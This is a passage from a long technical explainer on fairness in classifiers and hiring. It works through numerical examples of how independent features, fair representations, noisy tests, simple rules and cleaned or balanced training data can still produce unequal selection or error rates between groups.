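| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The labels are fair, the feature is independent of sex, and the most accurate program accepts everyone with the certificate. Within each sex, it makes as many false positives as false negatives, so it selects women and men at the same rate. But a capable woman has a 60% chance of being selected, compared with 90% for a capable man.

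Giving the program each applicant's sex would not change its decisions, because among both men and women, people with the certificate are more likely than not to do well, and people without it are more likely than not to do badly. The company could equalise the error rates by making less accurate decisions about men. If it followed the certificate for a quarter of the men and tossed a coin for the rest, men would also have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. With equal numbers of men and women, overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%, and no woman would benefit. Better evidence about women would reduce the difference without this loss.

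Shen and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding that predictions are fair by every definition if the features carry no information about the group. They point out that error rates can still be as unequal as possible. For example, suppose that half of each sex has the certificate, and that the people who do well are the men with it and the women without it. Half of each sex then does well. If men are 90% of the applicants, the most accurate blind program accepts everyone with the certificate and rejects everyone else, so it is right about every man and wrong about every woman.

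This is possible because the certificate is independent of sex among all applicants but not among those who would do well. In that group, all the men have the certificate and none of the women do. Unlike in the previous example, giving the program each applicant's sex would remove every error.

Zhao and Gordon prove a bound that covers both examples. The difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of

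- the error rate of the best possible rule for each group, added together,
- the total variation distance between the groups' features, and
- the share of people about whom the two groups' best rules disagree.

Independence makes only the distance zero. In the first certificate example, the best rules have error rates of 10% for men and 40% for women, so the bound is 50 points and the actual difference is 30. In the second example, each group has a perfect rule, but the two rules give different predictions for everyone, so the bound and the actual difference are both 100 points.

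### The protected attribute as an extra input

A selection gap can return if the program receives sex as well as independent features. The features and sex together are not independent of sex, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose again that half of each sex has the certificate, but with different success rates.

| Applicants | Would do well | Blind program | Group-aware program |
|---|---|---|---|
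| Men with the certificate | 70% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Men without it | 10% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Women with the certificate | 45% | Accepts | Rejects |
| Women without it | 35% | Rejects | Rejects |

Both base rates are 40%. With equal numbers of men and women, 57.5% of all applicants with the certificate would do well, so the blind program accepts everyone who has it, which is half of each sex. The group-aware program rejects women with the certificate because only 45% of them would do well, so it selects half of the men and none of the women.

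The group-aware program is more accurate than the blind program, at 70% compared with 67.5%. All of the improvement comes from decisions about women, where accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. But the group-aware program selects none of the women who would do well, while the blind program selects 56% of them. Both programs select 87.5% of the men who would do well.

The group-aware program's scores are 0.7 and 0.1 for men and 0.45 and 0.35 for women, so both groups average 0.4, as the theorem on supplying the protected attribute requires. The gap in its predictions comes entirely from the cut-off of one half, because one of the two scores for men is above it and both scores for women are below it.

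A company could also accept half of the men and no women without giving sex to the model, by applying a cut-off of 0.5 to men's scores and 0.6 to women's. This is why the proof requires both the classifier and the cut-off to ignore the protected attribute.

### Features that are independent only one at a time

The proof also requires the features to be independent of the group when taken together, so checking each one separately is not enough. Suppose each applicant's file records two coin flips. The first coin is fair for everyone. The second always matches the first for men and never matches it for women. Each coin then lands heads for half of the men and half of the women, so knowing one flip doesn't help predict an applicant's sex, but knowing both determines it.

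In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) construct a data set of eight people with two features. Any classifier that uses only one of the features has equal error rates in the two groups, but a classifier that uses both can accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They note that the same can happen with selection rates, because features can each be independent of the group without being jointly independent of it.

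In their data set, the features are unrelated to the labels, so only someone who wanted to discriminate would use them this way. Training a program for accuracy can also lead it to use features this way. If the company in the previous example added the two coins to its blind program, the program could infer each applicant's sex from them and copy the group-aware decisions. It would select half of the men and none of the women, although it never received anyone's sex and each of its three features is, on its own, independent of sex.

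A feature's effect on fairness depends on which other features the classifier has. Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with 12 people in two groups, with favourable labels for half of each group. With three features, the most accurate classifier makes one error in each group by wrongly accepting one person. They then add a fourth feature that is equally common in both groups and among people with either label. This feature lets the classifier correct the error in one group but not the other, so it becomes more accurate overall, but its error rates now differ between the groups.

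An auditor should therefore try to guess the protected attribute from all the features at once. Parikh and colleagues do this with several kinds of model, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, because one kind may detect a relationship that another misses. Failure to guess the group is evidence of independence, but not proof. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when features can take unlimited values, two groups can pass any finite list of comparisons and still differ in some other way, even when base rates are equal.

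### Representations that hide the group

If features are not independent of the group, a data owner can try to transform them so that they are. The owner then shares the transformed version, called a representation, in place of the original features. The aim of fair representation learning is to find a transformation that hides the protected attribute and keeps as much other information as possible. One common method trains a second model, called an adversary, to predict the group from the representation, and adjusts the representation until the adversary fails.

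If the representation is independent of the group, the proof covers every classifier that anyone builds on it, including one designed to discriminate. This is attractive because the data's owner would not need to know or trust the people who use it. But the provable guarantee is much narrower than the promise Lechner and colleagues quote from an early paper on the method, that a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

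#### Guarantees for one population

Equal selection rates are achievable for a single known population. But the owner has only a sample from that population, and a representation that hides the group in the sample may not hide it elsewhere. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* by testing the representation on data they did not use to design it.

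The owner first chooses the largest acceptable selection gap and a confidence level. The method splits the data in two and uses one part to learn a representation and train an adversary. It then measures the gap in the adversary's guesses on the other part and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is within the limit, the method releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

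The guarantee holds only if future people come from the same population as the data and the adversary is close to the best possible one. A weak adversary would make an unsafe representation look safe. In tests on three real data sets, six competing methods either exceeded the chosen limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately.

#### A change of population

The guarantee can fail when the population changes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation guarantees equal selection rates in every population. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others must accept at least one person in one group and reject at least one person in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, it accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

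A change in the sizes of the groups is harmless by itself, because each selection rate is the share of one group that is selected. For example, a representation might be designed on data with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, then used by a bank branch for 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. A change in the mix of features within a group can be harmful, and it is likely when different branches or employers attract different applicants.

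Even a change that affects both groups equally can create a selection gap. In the first certificate example, 90% of capable men and 60% of capable women have the certificate, as do 10% of the other men and 40% of the other women. Suppose better training raises the share of people who are capable from 50% to 70% for both sexes, and these percentages stay the same. The share of men with the certificate becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, and the share of women becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The labels are still fair, but the same program now has a 12-point selection gap.

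Equal error rates would stay equal under this kind of change in base rates, because they compare only people with the same label. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for a fixed classifier, and Parikh and colleagues prove the matching result for representations. A representation that is independent of the group among people with the same label remains so when base rates change, but one that is independent of the group overall may not.

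#### Equal error rates for unknown tasks

A representation that guarantees equal error rates must be designed for a particular label. The certificate was independent of sex but still produced unequal error rates, because it meant something different for men than for women. A data owner who does not know what others will predict cannot check for this.

Lechner and colleagues also consider an owner who knows of two different tasks in the same population, at least one of them with unequal base rates. They prove that no representation can guarantee equal error rates on both tasks and also allow perfect predictions on both. If perfect predictions are possible, someone could use the correct answers to one task as predictions for the other. For these to have equal error rates in both directions, the base rates must be equal on both tasks. (There is a trivial exception, when the two tasks always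 have opposite labels.)

Fair labels on both tasks avoid this conflict. For that situation, Shen and colleagues prove that if a representation is independent of the group and predicts the label perfectly, all seven of their fairness measures are satisfied, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. A representation can meet both conditions only when base rates are equal. They also prove that if it falls slightly short on independence or prediction, the unfairness is at most a constant times the larger shortfall.

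That constant depends on the sizes of the groups, and it can be large for a minority. In the example where the certificate has opposite meanings for men and women, it is independent of sex and predicts the label correctly for 90% of people. On the scale that Shen and colleagues use, the shortfall in prediction is 0.2. The true positive rates are 100% for men and zero for women, so the constant must be at least five.

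#### The cost when base rates differ

When the labels are unfair, independence also limits how useful the features can be. Matsui Smola and Smola consider features that are independent of the group both overall and among people with the same label. Each group's overall feature distribution is an average of the distributions for people with favourable and unfavourable labels, weighted by the group's base rate. These two distributions are the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, the overall distributions can match only if the features are distributed the same way for both labels. In that case, the features provide no information about the label.

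Partial independence leaves some room. For yes-or-no decisions, their result is

size of (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≤ (selection gap + larger error-rate gap) / (difference in base rates).

In the Adult data, as Zhao and Gordon prepared it, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, a difference of about 20 points. A classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group must therefore have gaps that add up to at least 12 points. With fair labels, the base rates are equal and this minimum is zero.

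Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on these data with an adversary trained to predict each person's sex. At one setting of the adversary's weight, the selection gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. The difference between the error rates for men and women fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. At ten times that weight, the selection gap was only slightly smaller, at 2.8 points, and the overall error rate rose to 20.1%.

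Parikh and colleagues found that hiding the group could make error rates less equal. In their experiment on the Adult data, hiding the group reduced the selection gap from 40 points to four but increased the error-rate gap from 28 points to 40. A second version, which hid the group only among people with the same label, reduced the error-rate gap to eight points and left a selection gap of 17. It also predicted better than the first version.

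Such methods may also reduce accuracy. According to *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, existing techniques can make every classifier that uses a representation select groups equally, but they offer weak guarantees of accuracy or none. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that when future people resemble those in the training data, removing group information that an ordinary model would have used also removes information about the label. Many methods may avoid this loss only because they leave group information in the representation. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods do so, and they suggest that this explains some of the good results in earlier studies.

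## Economic models of unequal information

In the first certificate example, the same evidence predicted men's ability more accurately than women's. Economists have studied such situations since the 1970s as a source of statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses a worker's group to make up for limited information about the individual. Edmund Phelps set out the best-known model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, then analyzed the case where two groups are equally skilled on average but a test measures one group's skill less precisely.

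Phelps mostly assumed that Black workers were less skilled on average and that test scores predicted skill more reliably for them than for white workers. Aigner and Cain instead assumed equal average skill, because they define discrimination as unequal pay for equal ability. They also assumed that test scores predicted skill less reliably for Black workers, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students.

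### How an employer estimates skill

In the model, a worker's test score y is their true skill q plus a random error u, which is zero on average. Skills and errors both follow bell curves. The employer knows the average skill a of the worker's group, but sees only a score for the individual. The best estimate of that person's skill is

estimate = (1 − γ)a + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

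Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation, and γ is the test's reliability. If the test is perfect, γ is 1 and the employer relies on the score alone. If the test is pure noise, γ is 0 and the employer uses only the group average. Otherwise the estimate lies between the score and the group average, because a very high score is probably partly due to luck.

Suppose men's and women's skills both average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The test's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for men and 10 for women, so its reliability is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. If a man and a woman both score 120, the employer estimates his skill at 116 and hers at 110. If both score 80, the employer estimates his skill at 84 and hers at 90.

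If the employer hires everyone and pays each worker their estimated skill, men and women earn the same on average. Each group's average score is a, so its average estimate is (1 − γ)a + γa = a. High-scoring women earn less than men with the same score, low-scoring women earn more, and the differences cancel. Aigner and Cain therefore concluded that this version of the model contains no discrimination between groups. However, equally skilled individuals are paid unequally, since women whose true skill is 120 earn 110 on average and men with the same skill earn 116 on average.

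*Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to graduates in India. Employers know less about individual graduates from the disadvantaged group, so those graduates' pay depends more on the group's average and less on their own merits.

Equal average pay also requires the employer to be right about the group averages. Suppose the employer wrongly believes that women's average skill is 90 rather than 100. Women's average pay falls to 95 with a reliability of 0.5, but only to 98 with a reliability of 0.8, because the employer relies less on the false belief. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) proves a more general result. Under certain conditions, if employers underestimate one of two equally skilled groups, the other group earns more on average when it has both a better reputation and more informative signals. Aigner and Cain doubted that such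 mistakes would last, because competitors with more accurate beliefs would drive the mistaken employers out of business.

Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike risk and pay less when they are unsure of a worker's skill. The uncertainty left after the test is Var(q)(1 − γ), which is 20 for men and 50 for women in the example. An employer who deducted a tenth of this figure would pay men 98 and women 95 on average. They thought such deductions were too small to explain real pay gaps, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30% for workers with the same schooling. Large firms can absorb the risk, and the employers who mind it least would bid up the wages of the underpaid group.

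### Hiring above a bar

Equal average estimates do not guarantee equal treatment when the employer hires only people whose estimates exceed a cutoff. The standard deviation of the estimates is √γ times that of true skill, or 8.9 for men and 7.1 for women. Women's estimates cluster more tightly around 100, so fewer women have very high estimates. With a cutoff of 110, the employer hires 13.2% of men and 7.9% of women, although 15.9% of each sex has a true skill above 110. A man needs a score of 112.5 to reach the cutoff, and a woman needs 120.

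A low bar has the opposite effect. If the employer sets the bar at 90, it hires 87% of men and 92% of women, because few women have very low estimates. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and the bar is at the average skill. If hiring mistakes are costly, the employer hires half of the white workers and none of the Black workers. They thought this model fitted college admissions better than most jobs.

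Recent models treat information more realistically. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), employers combine an objective signal that is equally precise for everyone with a subjective one that is less precise for minority applicants. They give the subjective signal more weight in jobs that involve more analytical and interpersonal work, so its unequal precision matters more in those jobs. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) studies applicants who bear a cost to signal their quality. Groups with noisier signals have lower approval rates and lower average payoffs, as in the older theory, but greater precision may widen the inequality between strong and weak applicants.

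### Blind and group-aware selection

So far, the employer has known each applicant's sex and how reliable the test is for each sex. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) compares this employer with one that takes the highest scores, either because it does not know that the test is less reliable for one group or because it is not allowed to use group membership. In the simplest version of the model, quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, and scores are right on average but noisier for one group. Each employer selects a fixed share of all applicants.

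In the hiring example, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and the company hires the top 10%.

| Rule | Men hired | Women hired | Average skill of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, ignoring sex | 7.4% | 12.6% | 113.6 |
| Highest estimated skill, using sex | 12.6% | 7.4% | 114.2 |
| Highest scores within each sex, at equal rates | 10% | 10% | 114.1 |

The blind rule favours women because noise spreads their scores out, so more of them score very high by luck. The group-aware rule discounts those scores and favours men. Emelianov and colleagues prove that the two rules always favour opposite groups in this version of the model, and that the blind rule favours men and the group-aware rule favours women when the selector accepts more than half of the applicants.

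They also prove that equal selection rates give higher average quality than the blind rule, except when the blind rule selects exactly half of the applicants, in which case its rates are already equal. In the table, equal rates raise the average skill of those hired by half a point. Equal rates cannot improve on the group-aware rule, which already makes the best use of the information, but here the loss is only about 0.15 points. With one noisy test, then, a company that has been ignoring sex can hire better people by equalizing its selection rates.

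That result assumes that the scores are not biased against either group and that the selector decides once. An earlier version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), adds a second stage, in which the selector learns the true quality of everyone on a shortlist. Equal rates on the shortlist still improve the final selection if the shortlist is very long or only slightly longer than the final list. At lengths in between, they can lower the quality of the final selection, though by much less than they raise it in the other cases.

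### The same effect in a classifier

A classifier that predicts a yes-or-no label behaves like the employer with a bar. Leino and colleagues' bell-curve model, used earlier to show how a cut-off over-predicts the more common outcome, also shows what happens to qualified people in each group. Suppose 30% of each of two groups is qualified, and the classifier receives each person's group and one signal, such as a test result. As before, D is the distance between the average signals of qualified and unqualified people, in standard deviations. D is 2 in the well-measured group and 0.5 in the poorly measured group.

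If x is a person's signal, measured in standard deviations from the average for unqualified people, the odds that the person is qualified are

(0.3 / 0.7) × exp(Dx − D²/2).

The most accurate classifier accepts people whose odds are better than even, which means those with

x > D/2 + ln(0.7/0.3) / D.

The well-measured group's cut-off of 1.42 is below the average signal of its qualified members, so 72% of them pass. The poorly measured group's cut-off of 1.94 is far above its qualified members' average of 0.5, so only 7% of them pass. Including unqualified people who pass by chance, the classifier selects 27% of the well-measured group and 4% of the poorly measured group.

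The labels are fair and the average score is 0.3 in both groups, so the whole 23-point gap comes from the cut-off. As before, the gap reverses when most people are qualified.

| Base rate | Group | Selection rate | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Well measured | 27% | 72% | 8% |
| 30% | Poorly measured | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | Well measured | 50% | 84% | 16% |
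| 50% | Poorly measured | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | Well measured | 73% | 92% | 28% |
| 70% | Poorly measured | 96% | 97% | 93% |

At a base rate of 70%, the classifier accepts nearly everyone in the poorly measured group, qualified or not, because a weak signal rarely provides strong evidence against anyone. At a base rate of 50%, the selection rates are equal, but a qualified person is still much more likely to be accepted in the well-measured group.

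If the classifier did not receive group membership, and the groups were the same size, it would use a cut-off of 1.51 for everyone. With a base rate of 30%, it would select 25% of the well-measured group and 9% of the poorly measured group. Withholding group membership narrows the gap here but does not reverse it, as it did in the hiring table. In that table, poor measurement spread women's scores more widely, so more of them were very high. Here, poor measurement leaves qualified people's signals close to those of unqualified people, so fewer are very high. Both kinds of test can be called "less precise", so an auditor who knows only that a test is less precise for one group cannot tell which group will be favoured by a rule that ignores group membership.

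### Simple rules

Employers and software developers sometimes discard information on purpose, to make a rule cheaper or easier to understand. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) analyse what happens when they do this and one group is disadvantaged. They assume that an applicant's features fully determine their productivity, so group membership makes no difference once all the features are known. They also assume that the more productive a combination of features is, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one. The groups' base rates therefore differ, unlike in the examples above.

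A simple rule, in their sense, sorts applicants by some features, ignores the others, and gives everyone in the same cell the cell's average productivity. Short decision trees work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results about such rules:

- For every simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as good at every admission rate, both in the average productivity of those admitted and in the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate it is strictly better on both counts.
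- If a simple rule ignores group membership, adding it makes the rule more efficient and gives the disadvantaged group fewer places.

They illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading application essays. As a numerical example, suppose 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants compete for 100 places. Productivity is 80 for applicants with strong essays and 40 for the rest, and 60 of the advantaged and 40 of the disadvantaged applicants have strong essays. If the college reads the essays, it admits those 100 people. If it stops reading them and ignores group membership, it must choose at random, which admits 50 from each group on average. But it could admit more productive students on average by using group membership, since the advantaged applicants average 64 and the disadvantaged ones 56. It would then admit all of the advantaged applicants and none of the disadvantaged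 ones, a 100-point gap in admission rates, compared with 20 points when it read the essays.

The first result also applies to this example. Suppose the college reads only the disadvantaged applicants' essays, admits the 40 with strong ones and fills the other 60 places at random. Admitted applicants' average productivity is then 65, up from 60 when all places are filled at random, and the disadvantaged group gets 62.5 places on average instead of 50. This better rule treats the groups differently, which the law may forbid.

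Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect their second result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after these laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race once they could no longer see the record. Machine learning methods also simplify by default. A decision tree, for example, stops dividing people into smaller cells when the remaining differences look too small to be reliable.

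### When prejudice selects the data

Employers' decisions also determine which outcomes the training data contain, because a company learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. In the police example near the start, officers' prejudice against a group lowered the algorithm's risk estimates for that group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and show that it also occurs in hiring, where prejudice puts fewer members of the group into the data instead of more. In both cases, bias reversal also requires the decision-maker to act on information that the data do not record.

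A manager interviews applicants with identical CVs. Each interview leaves the manager with one of three equally common impressions, which correspond to a 30%, 60% or 90% chance of success for applicants of either race. Nobody records the impression. The manager hires white applicants whose chance is at least 50%, but requires at least 80% for Black applicants. The white recruits therefore have either a 60% or a 90% chance of success, while all the Black recruits have a 90% chance. An algorithm that receives the CV and the applicant's race can learn three things from this history.

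| What the algorithm predicts | People in the training data | Score for white applicants | Score for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | Those hired | 75% | 90% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

The true chance of success is 60% for both groups. If the manager had used the 50% standard for everyone, the first row would show 75% for both. Prejudice therefore raises the algorithm's score for Black applicants and leaves the score for white applicants unchanged. Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern holds generally, because recruits who meet a stricter standard are better on average. As with the police searches, the algorithm inherits the prejudice if it predicts the decision itself. It also inherits the prejudice if it counts everyone the manager rejected as a failure.

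The reversal makes the scores more favourable but less accurate, since 90% is further from the truth than 75%. It may also not occur when the algorithm does not receive race, unless the other features reveal it. Rambachan and Roth simulated different degrees of prejudice by removing some of the searches from records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information. As the simulated prejudice against Black pedestrians increased, fewer of them ranked in the top half of predicted risk when the algorithm predicted whether they carried contraband, but more did when it predicted whether they would be searched.

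Unbiased labels therefore do not even determine which group the algorithm will score higher. In this case, every recorded outcome is accurate and the groups are equally able, but the algorithm still scores them differently. Rambachan and Roth add that the result could change if the original decision-makers could judge one group more accurately than another, as in the Phelps model.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

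The usual economic test for discrimination compares people from different groups who look the same to the decision-maker. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes the argument by sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager that economists overlook discrimination by institutions and structures. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, respond with a framework that covers both this and discrimination by individual decision-makers. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people from different groups who have the same signal. Total discrimination is a difference in outcomes between equally qualified people from different groups. Systemic discrimination is the difference in outcomes that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to both groups.

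Total discrimination is the sum of a direct part and a systemic part. In the classifier example with a base rate of 30%, a qualified person has a 72% chance of selection in the well-measured group and a 7% chance in the other, a difference of about 64 points before rounding. If the classifier applied the well-measured group's cut-off of 1.42 to everyone, 18% of the qualified people in the poorly measured group would pass. The systemic part is therefore 54 points, and the stricter cut-off for the poorly measured group accounts for the other 10. Applying the stricter cut-off to everyone instead gives a systemic part of 45 points and a direct part of 20. Either way, an audit that checked only whether people with the same signal got the same answer would miss most of the difference.

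The answer also depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and white patients, and who reach different but correct findings because they make different comparisons. The first compares patients with identical medical files and finds a slight preference for Black patients. The second compares patients who gave nurses the same history and finds a slight preference for white patients, because the nurses recorded white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large preference for white patients. In the example, Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, so their files are less informative.

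Bohren and colleagues distinguish this lack of information from signals that are too low for one group. A decision-maker who knows that a group's signals are ten points too low can add ten points, but no such correction works for a noisy signal. To treat equally qualified people alike, the decision-maker must collect better information about the poorly measured group or ignore some of the information about the other group.

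Earlier decisions can create such differences in evidence. In the published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report two field experiments on hiring. In the first, employers discriminated more by race against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers valued highly. In the second, differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women led to unequal hiring in science and engineering.

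### Whether an information gap is discrimination

Aigner and Cain describe employers who hire only on expected productivity as free of racial bias, but they still call the resulting gap "economic discrimination". They grant that someone could reject that label by counting a worker's ability to produce a reliable test score as part of the worker's productivity.

Those who deny that the gap is discrimination can point out that the classifier uses the best available estimate for everyone and applies one standard, a probability above one half. Some errors about individuals are unavoidable in any group. Equalising the selection rates would mean lowering the cut-off for the poorly measured group from 1.94 to 0.78, so that 27% of the group is selected. The classifier would then accept 39% of the group's qualified members instead of 7%, but its accuracy for the group would fall from 70.4% to 66.5%.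 About 57% of the people it selected from that group would be unqualified, compared with 20% of those it selected from the other. The one-half standard also favours the poorly measured group when the base rate is 70%.

The reply is that the same standard applies only to the estimates. Members of the poorly measured group need a stronger signal to meet it, and those who are qualified fare far worse than equally qualified people in the other group. The group's advantage at high base rates does not make up for this, because it mostly benefits unqualified people. US law does not always accept equal rules as a defence either. Bohren and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule was the same for everyone, but it excluded Black employees who could do the work but had no diploma,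 partly because schools had discriminated against them. The diploma requirement had no bearing on the job, so the case does not settle what a company owes people whom a relevant test measures poorly.

Calling a prediction the "best available estimate" also treats the test as fixed, when the company has usually chosen it and may find a better one worth paying for. If the signal for the poorly measured group became as good as the other group's, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 86%. Even a signal with averages 1 apart instead of 0.5 would raise accuracy to 75% and the selection rate from 4% to 17%. Aigner and Cain expected employers to notice such opportunities. They argued that a large penalty for one group would create a market for tests suited to it, much as foreign workers can take tests in their own language, and that the pay gap should not exceed the cost of better information.

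That incentive can be weak when places are scarce. In the company that hires the top 10% on estimated skill, a test as reliable for women as for men would raise the average skill of those hired from 114.2 to 115.7. Because the company tests ten applicants for each one it hires, the gain is only 0.15 skill points per applicant tested. The better test would also raise the share of women hired from 7.4% to 10%, but the company has no financial reason to count what able women lose when it rejects them. The test can therefore cost more than it is worth to the company, even when adding the benefit to those women would justify the cost.

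## Experiments with cleaned and balanced training data

A company that cannot improve its test can still change its training data. It can clean the labels, or it can balance the data, which here means choosing records so that each outcome is equally common among men and women. Either method can produce fair labels. Researchers have tried both and often still found gaps in the predictions, although the size of those gaps varied widely with the data and the measure.

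### Two early trials of data cleaning

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested cleaned versions of the Adult, 2011 Canadian census, German credit and COMPAS data sets. For each data set, they trained a model with a method called CV, which is designed to select men and women at nearly equal rates. They replaced the recorded labels with that model's predictions and then trained five standard classifiers on the new labels. The table shows the gap between men and women.

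| Data | New labels | Bayesian network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.248 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| Canada | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| COMPAS | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

On the Adult data, a label gap of less than one percentage point became a prediction gap of 9 to 25 points. The gap hardly changed on the Canadian and COMPAS data and shrank on the German data. Liu and colleagues conclude that discrimination in a classifier is independent of discrimination in its training data.

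Their own results are evidence against this. On the Canadian and COMPAS data, every classifier's gap was within 1.2 points of the gap in the labels. By the net-error identity, only errors can make the two gaps differ, and these classifiers made few errors, with rates of 4% on the Canadian data and 6 to 9% on COMPAS.

Only the Adult and Canadian labels were fair by the paper's standard, which allows a gap of up to five points. The CV method left gaps of about 10 and 14 points in the other two data sets. The evidence that fair labels can lead to unfair predictions therefore comes from the Adult data alone. The five classifiers all learned from the same labels, so their results are not independent evidence.

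Those labels were also unusual because another model had produced them. The classifiers got 7 to 11% of the new Adult labels wrong, compared with 19% when Liu and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier on recorded incomes. A model's labels are easier to predict because they follow a fixed pattern in its inputs, while people's incomes also depend on much that a census does not record. Using a model to produce the labels may also help explain the gap. To select men and women at equal rates when their features differ, a model usually has to favour some women over men with the same features, and a classifier that copies those decisions imperfectly can lose part of the correction.

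Liu and colleagues also measured the gaps on the same records they had used for training. This probably matters little for the Adult result, because they had reduced each person to at most ten yes-or-no features. Those features allow at most 1,024 combinations for 48,842 people, so the classifiers had little opportunity to memorise individuals. It matters more for the German data, which have about 20 features and only 1,000 people.

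One of the German results also contains a mistake. The decision tree reportedly had an accuracy of 79% overall but an average of only 34% across the two outcomes. If two accuracies average 34%, neither can exceed 68%, so the overall accuracy cannot either.

Zhang and colleagues avoided testing on the training data by simulating a whole population. They reduced every attribute in the Adult data to two values and fitted a causal model to the result, whereas Ashurst and colleagues simulated random causal graphs. In the simulated population, the share of people with high incomes is 13 percentage points higher among men than among women. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 training samples of each of three sizes and calculated the gap each resulting classifier would have in the population. These are the average gaps for decision trees.

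| Training records | No cleaning | Labels cleaned | Labels cleaned, errors corrected | Features altered, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Cleaning the labels by massaging left a gap of at most 0.004 in the training data. The gap in the predictions fell only by about half, the weaker of the two results that Kamiran and Calders had thought likely. Increasing the training data twentyfold made little difference, so the remaining gap was not mainly due to small samples.

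Zhang and colleagues then corrected the classifier's errors by randomly flipping some of its predictions, with a separate probability for each sex, until the error bias was below five points. This reduced the gap to less than two points. The correction requires knowing each person's sex, and random flips usually make predictions less accurate. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy an employer would lose.

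The last column shows a method called disparate impact removal, which alters the features. It left a gap of 9 to 11 points even after the same correction of errors, because new applicants arrive with unaltered features. Suppose men average 60 on a test and women average 50. The method might shift the marks so that both sexes average 55, and the classifier might then learn to accept everyone above 55. Among new applicants, who still have their original marks, more men than women would pass. The company could shift the new marks in the same way, but it would have to know each applicant's sex. (Zhang and colleagues also report that this method almost eliminated the gap in the training data, without explaining how altering features could change a gap in labels.)

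They therefore advise changing only the labels. New applicants then have the same mix of features as the training records, so the gap in the training data helps predict the gap in use. If the label gap and the error bias add up to no more than a chosen limit, the population gap will stay within that limit plus a margin for sampling error, with a calculable probability. This guarantee does not cover reweighing and sampling, because they change the mix of features in the training data. The experiment tested neither method, and its results after cleaning cover only decision trees and one simulated population.

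### Balanced images and records

Balancing removes some records and leaves the labels on the rest unchanged. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this with two photo collections: imSitu, which shows people doing things such as cooking, and COCO, which shows people with everyday objects. In imSitu, women are shown cooking twice as often as men, and models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. The researchers removed images from the training data until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

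They measured what they call leakage, which is how often a second model, the attacker, can guess a person's gender from the labels or from the first model's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before balancing, the attacker was right for 68% of people in imSitu when it used the true labels and for 77% when it used the model's outputs. After balancing, its accuracy fell close to chance with the labels, at 54%, but only to 75% with the model's outputs.

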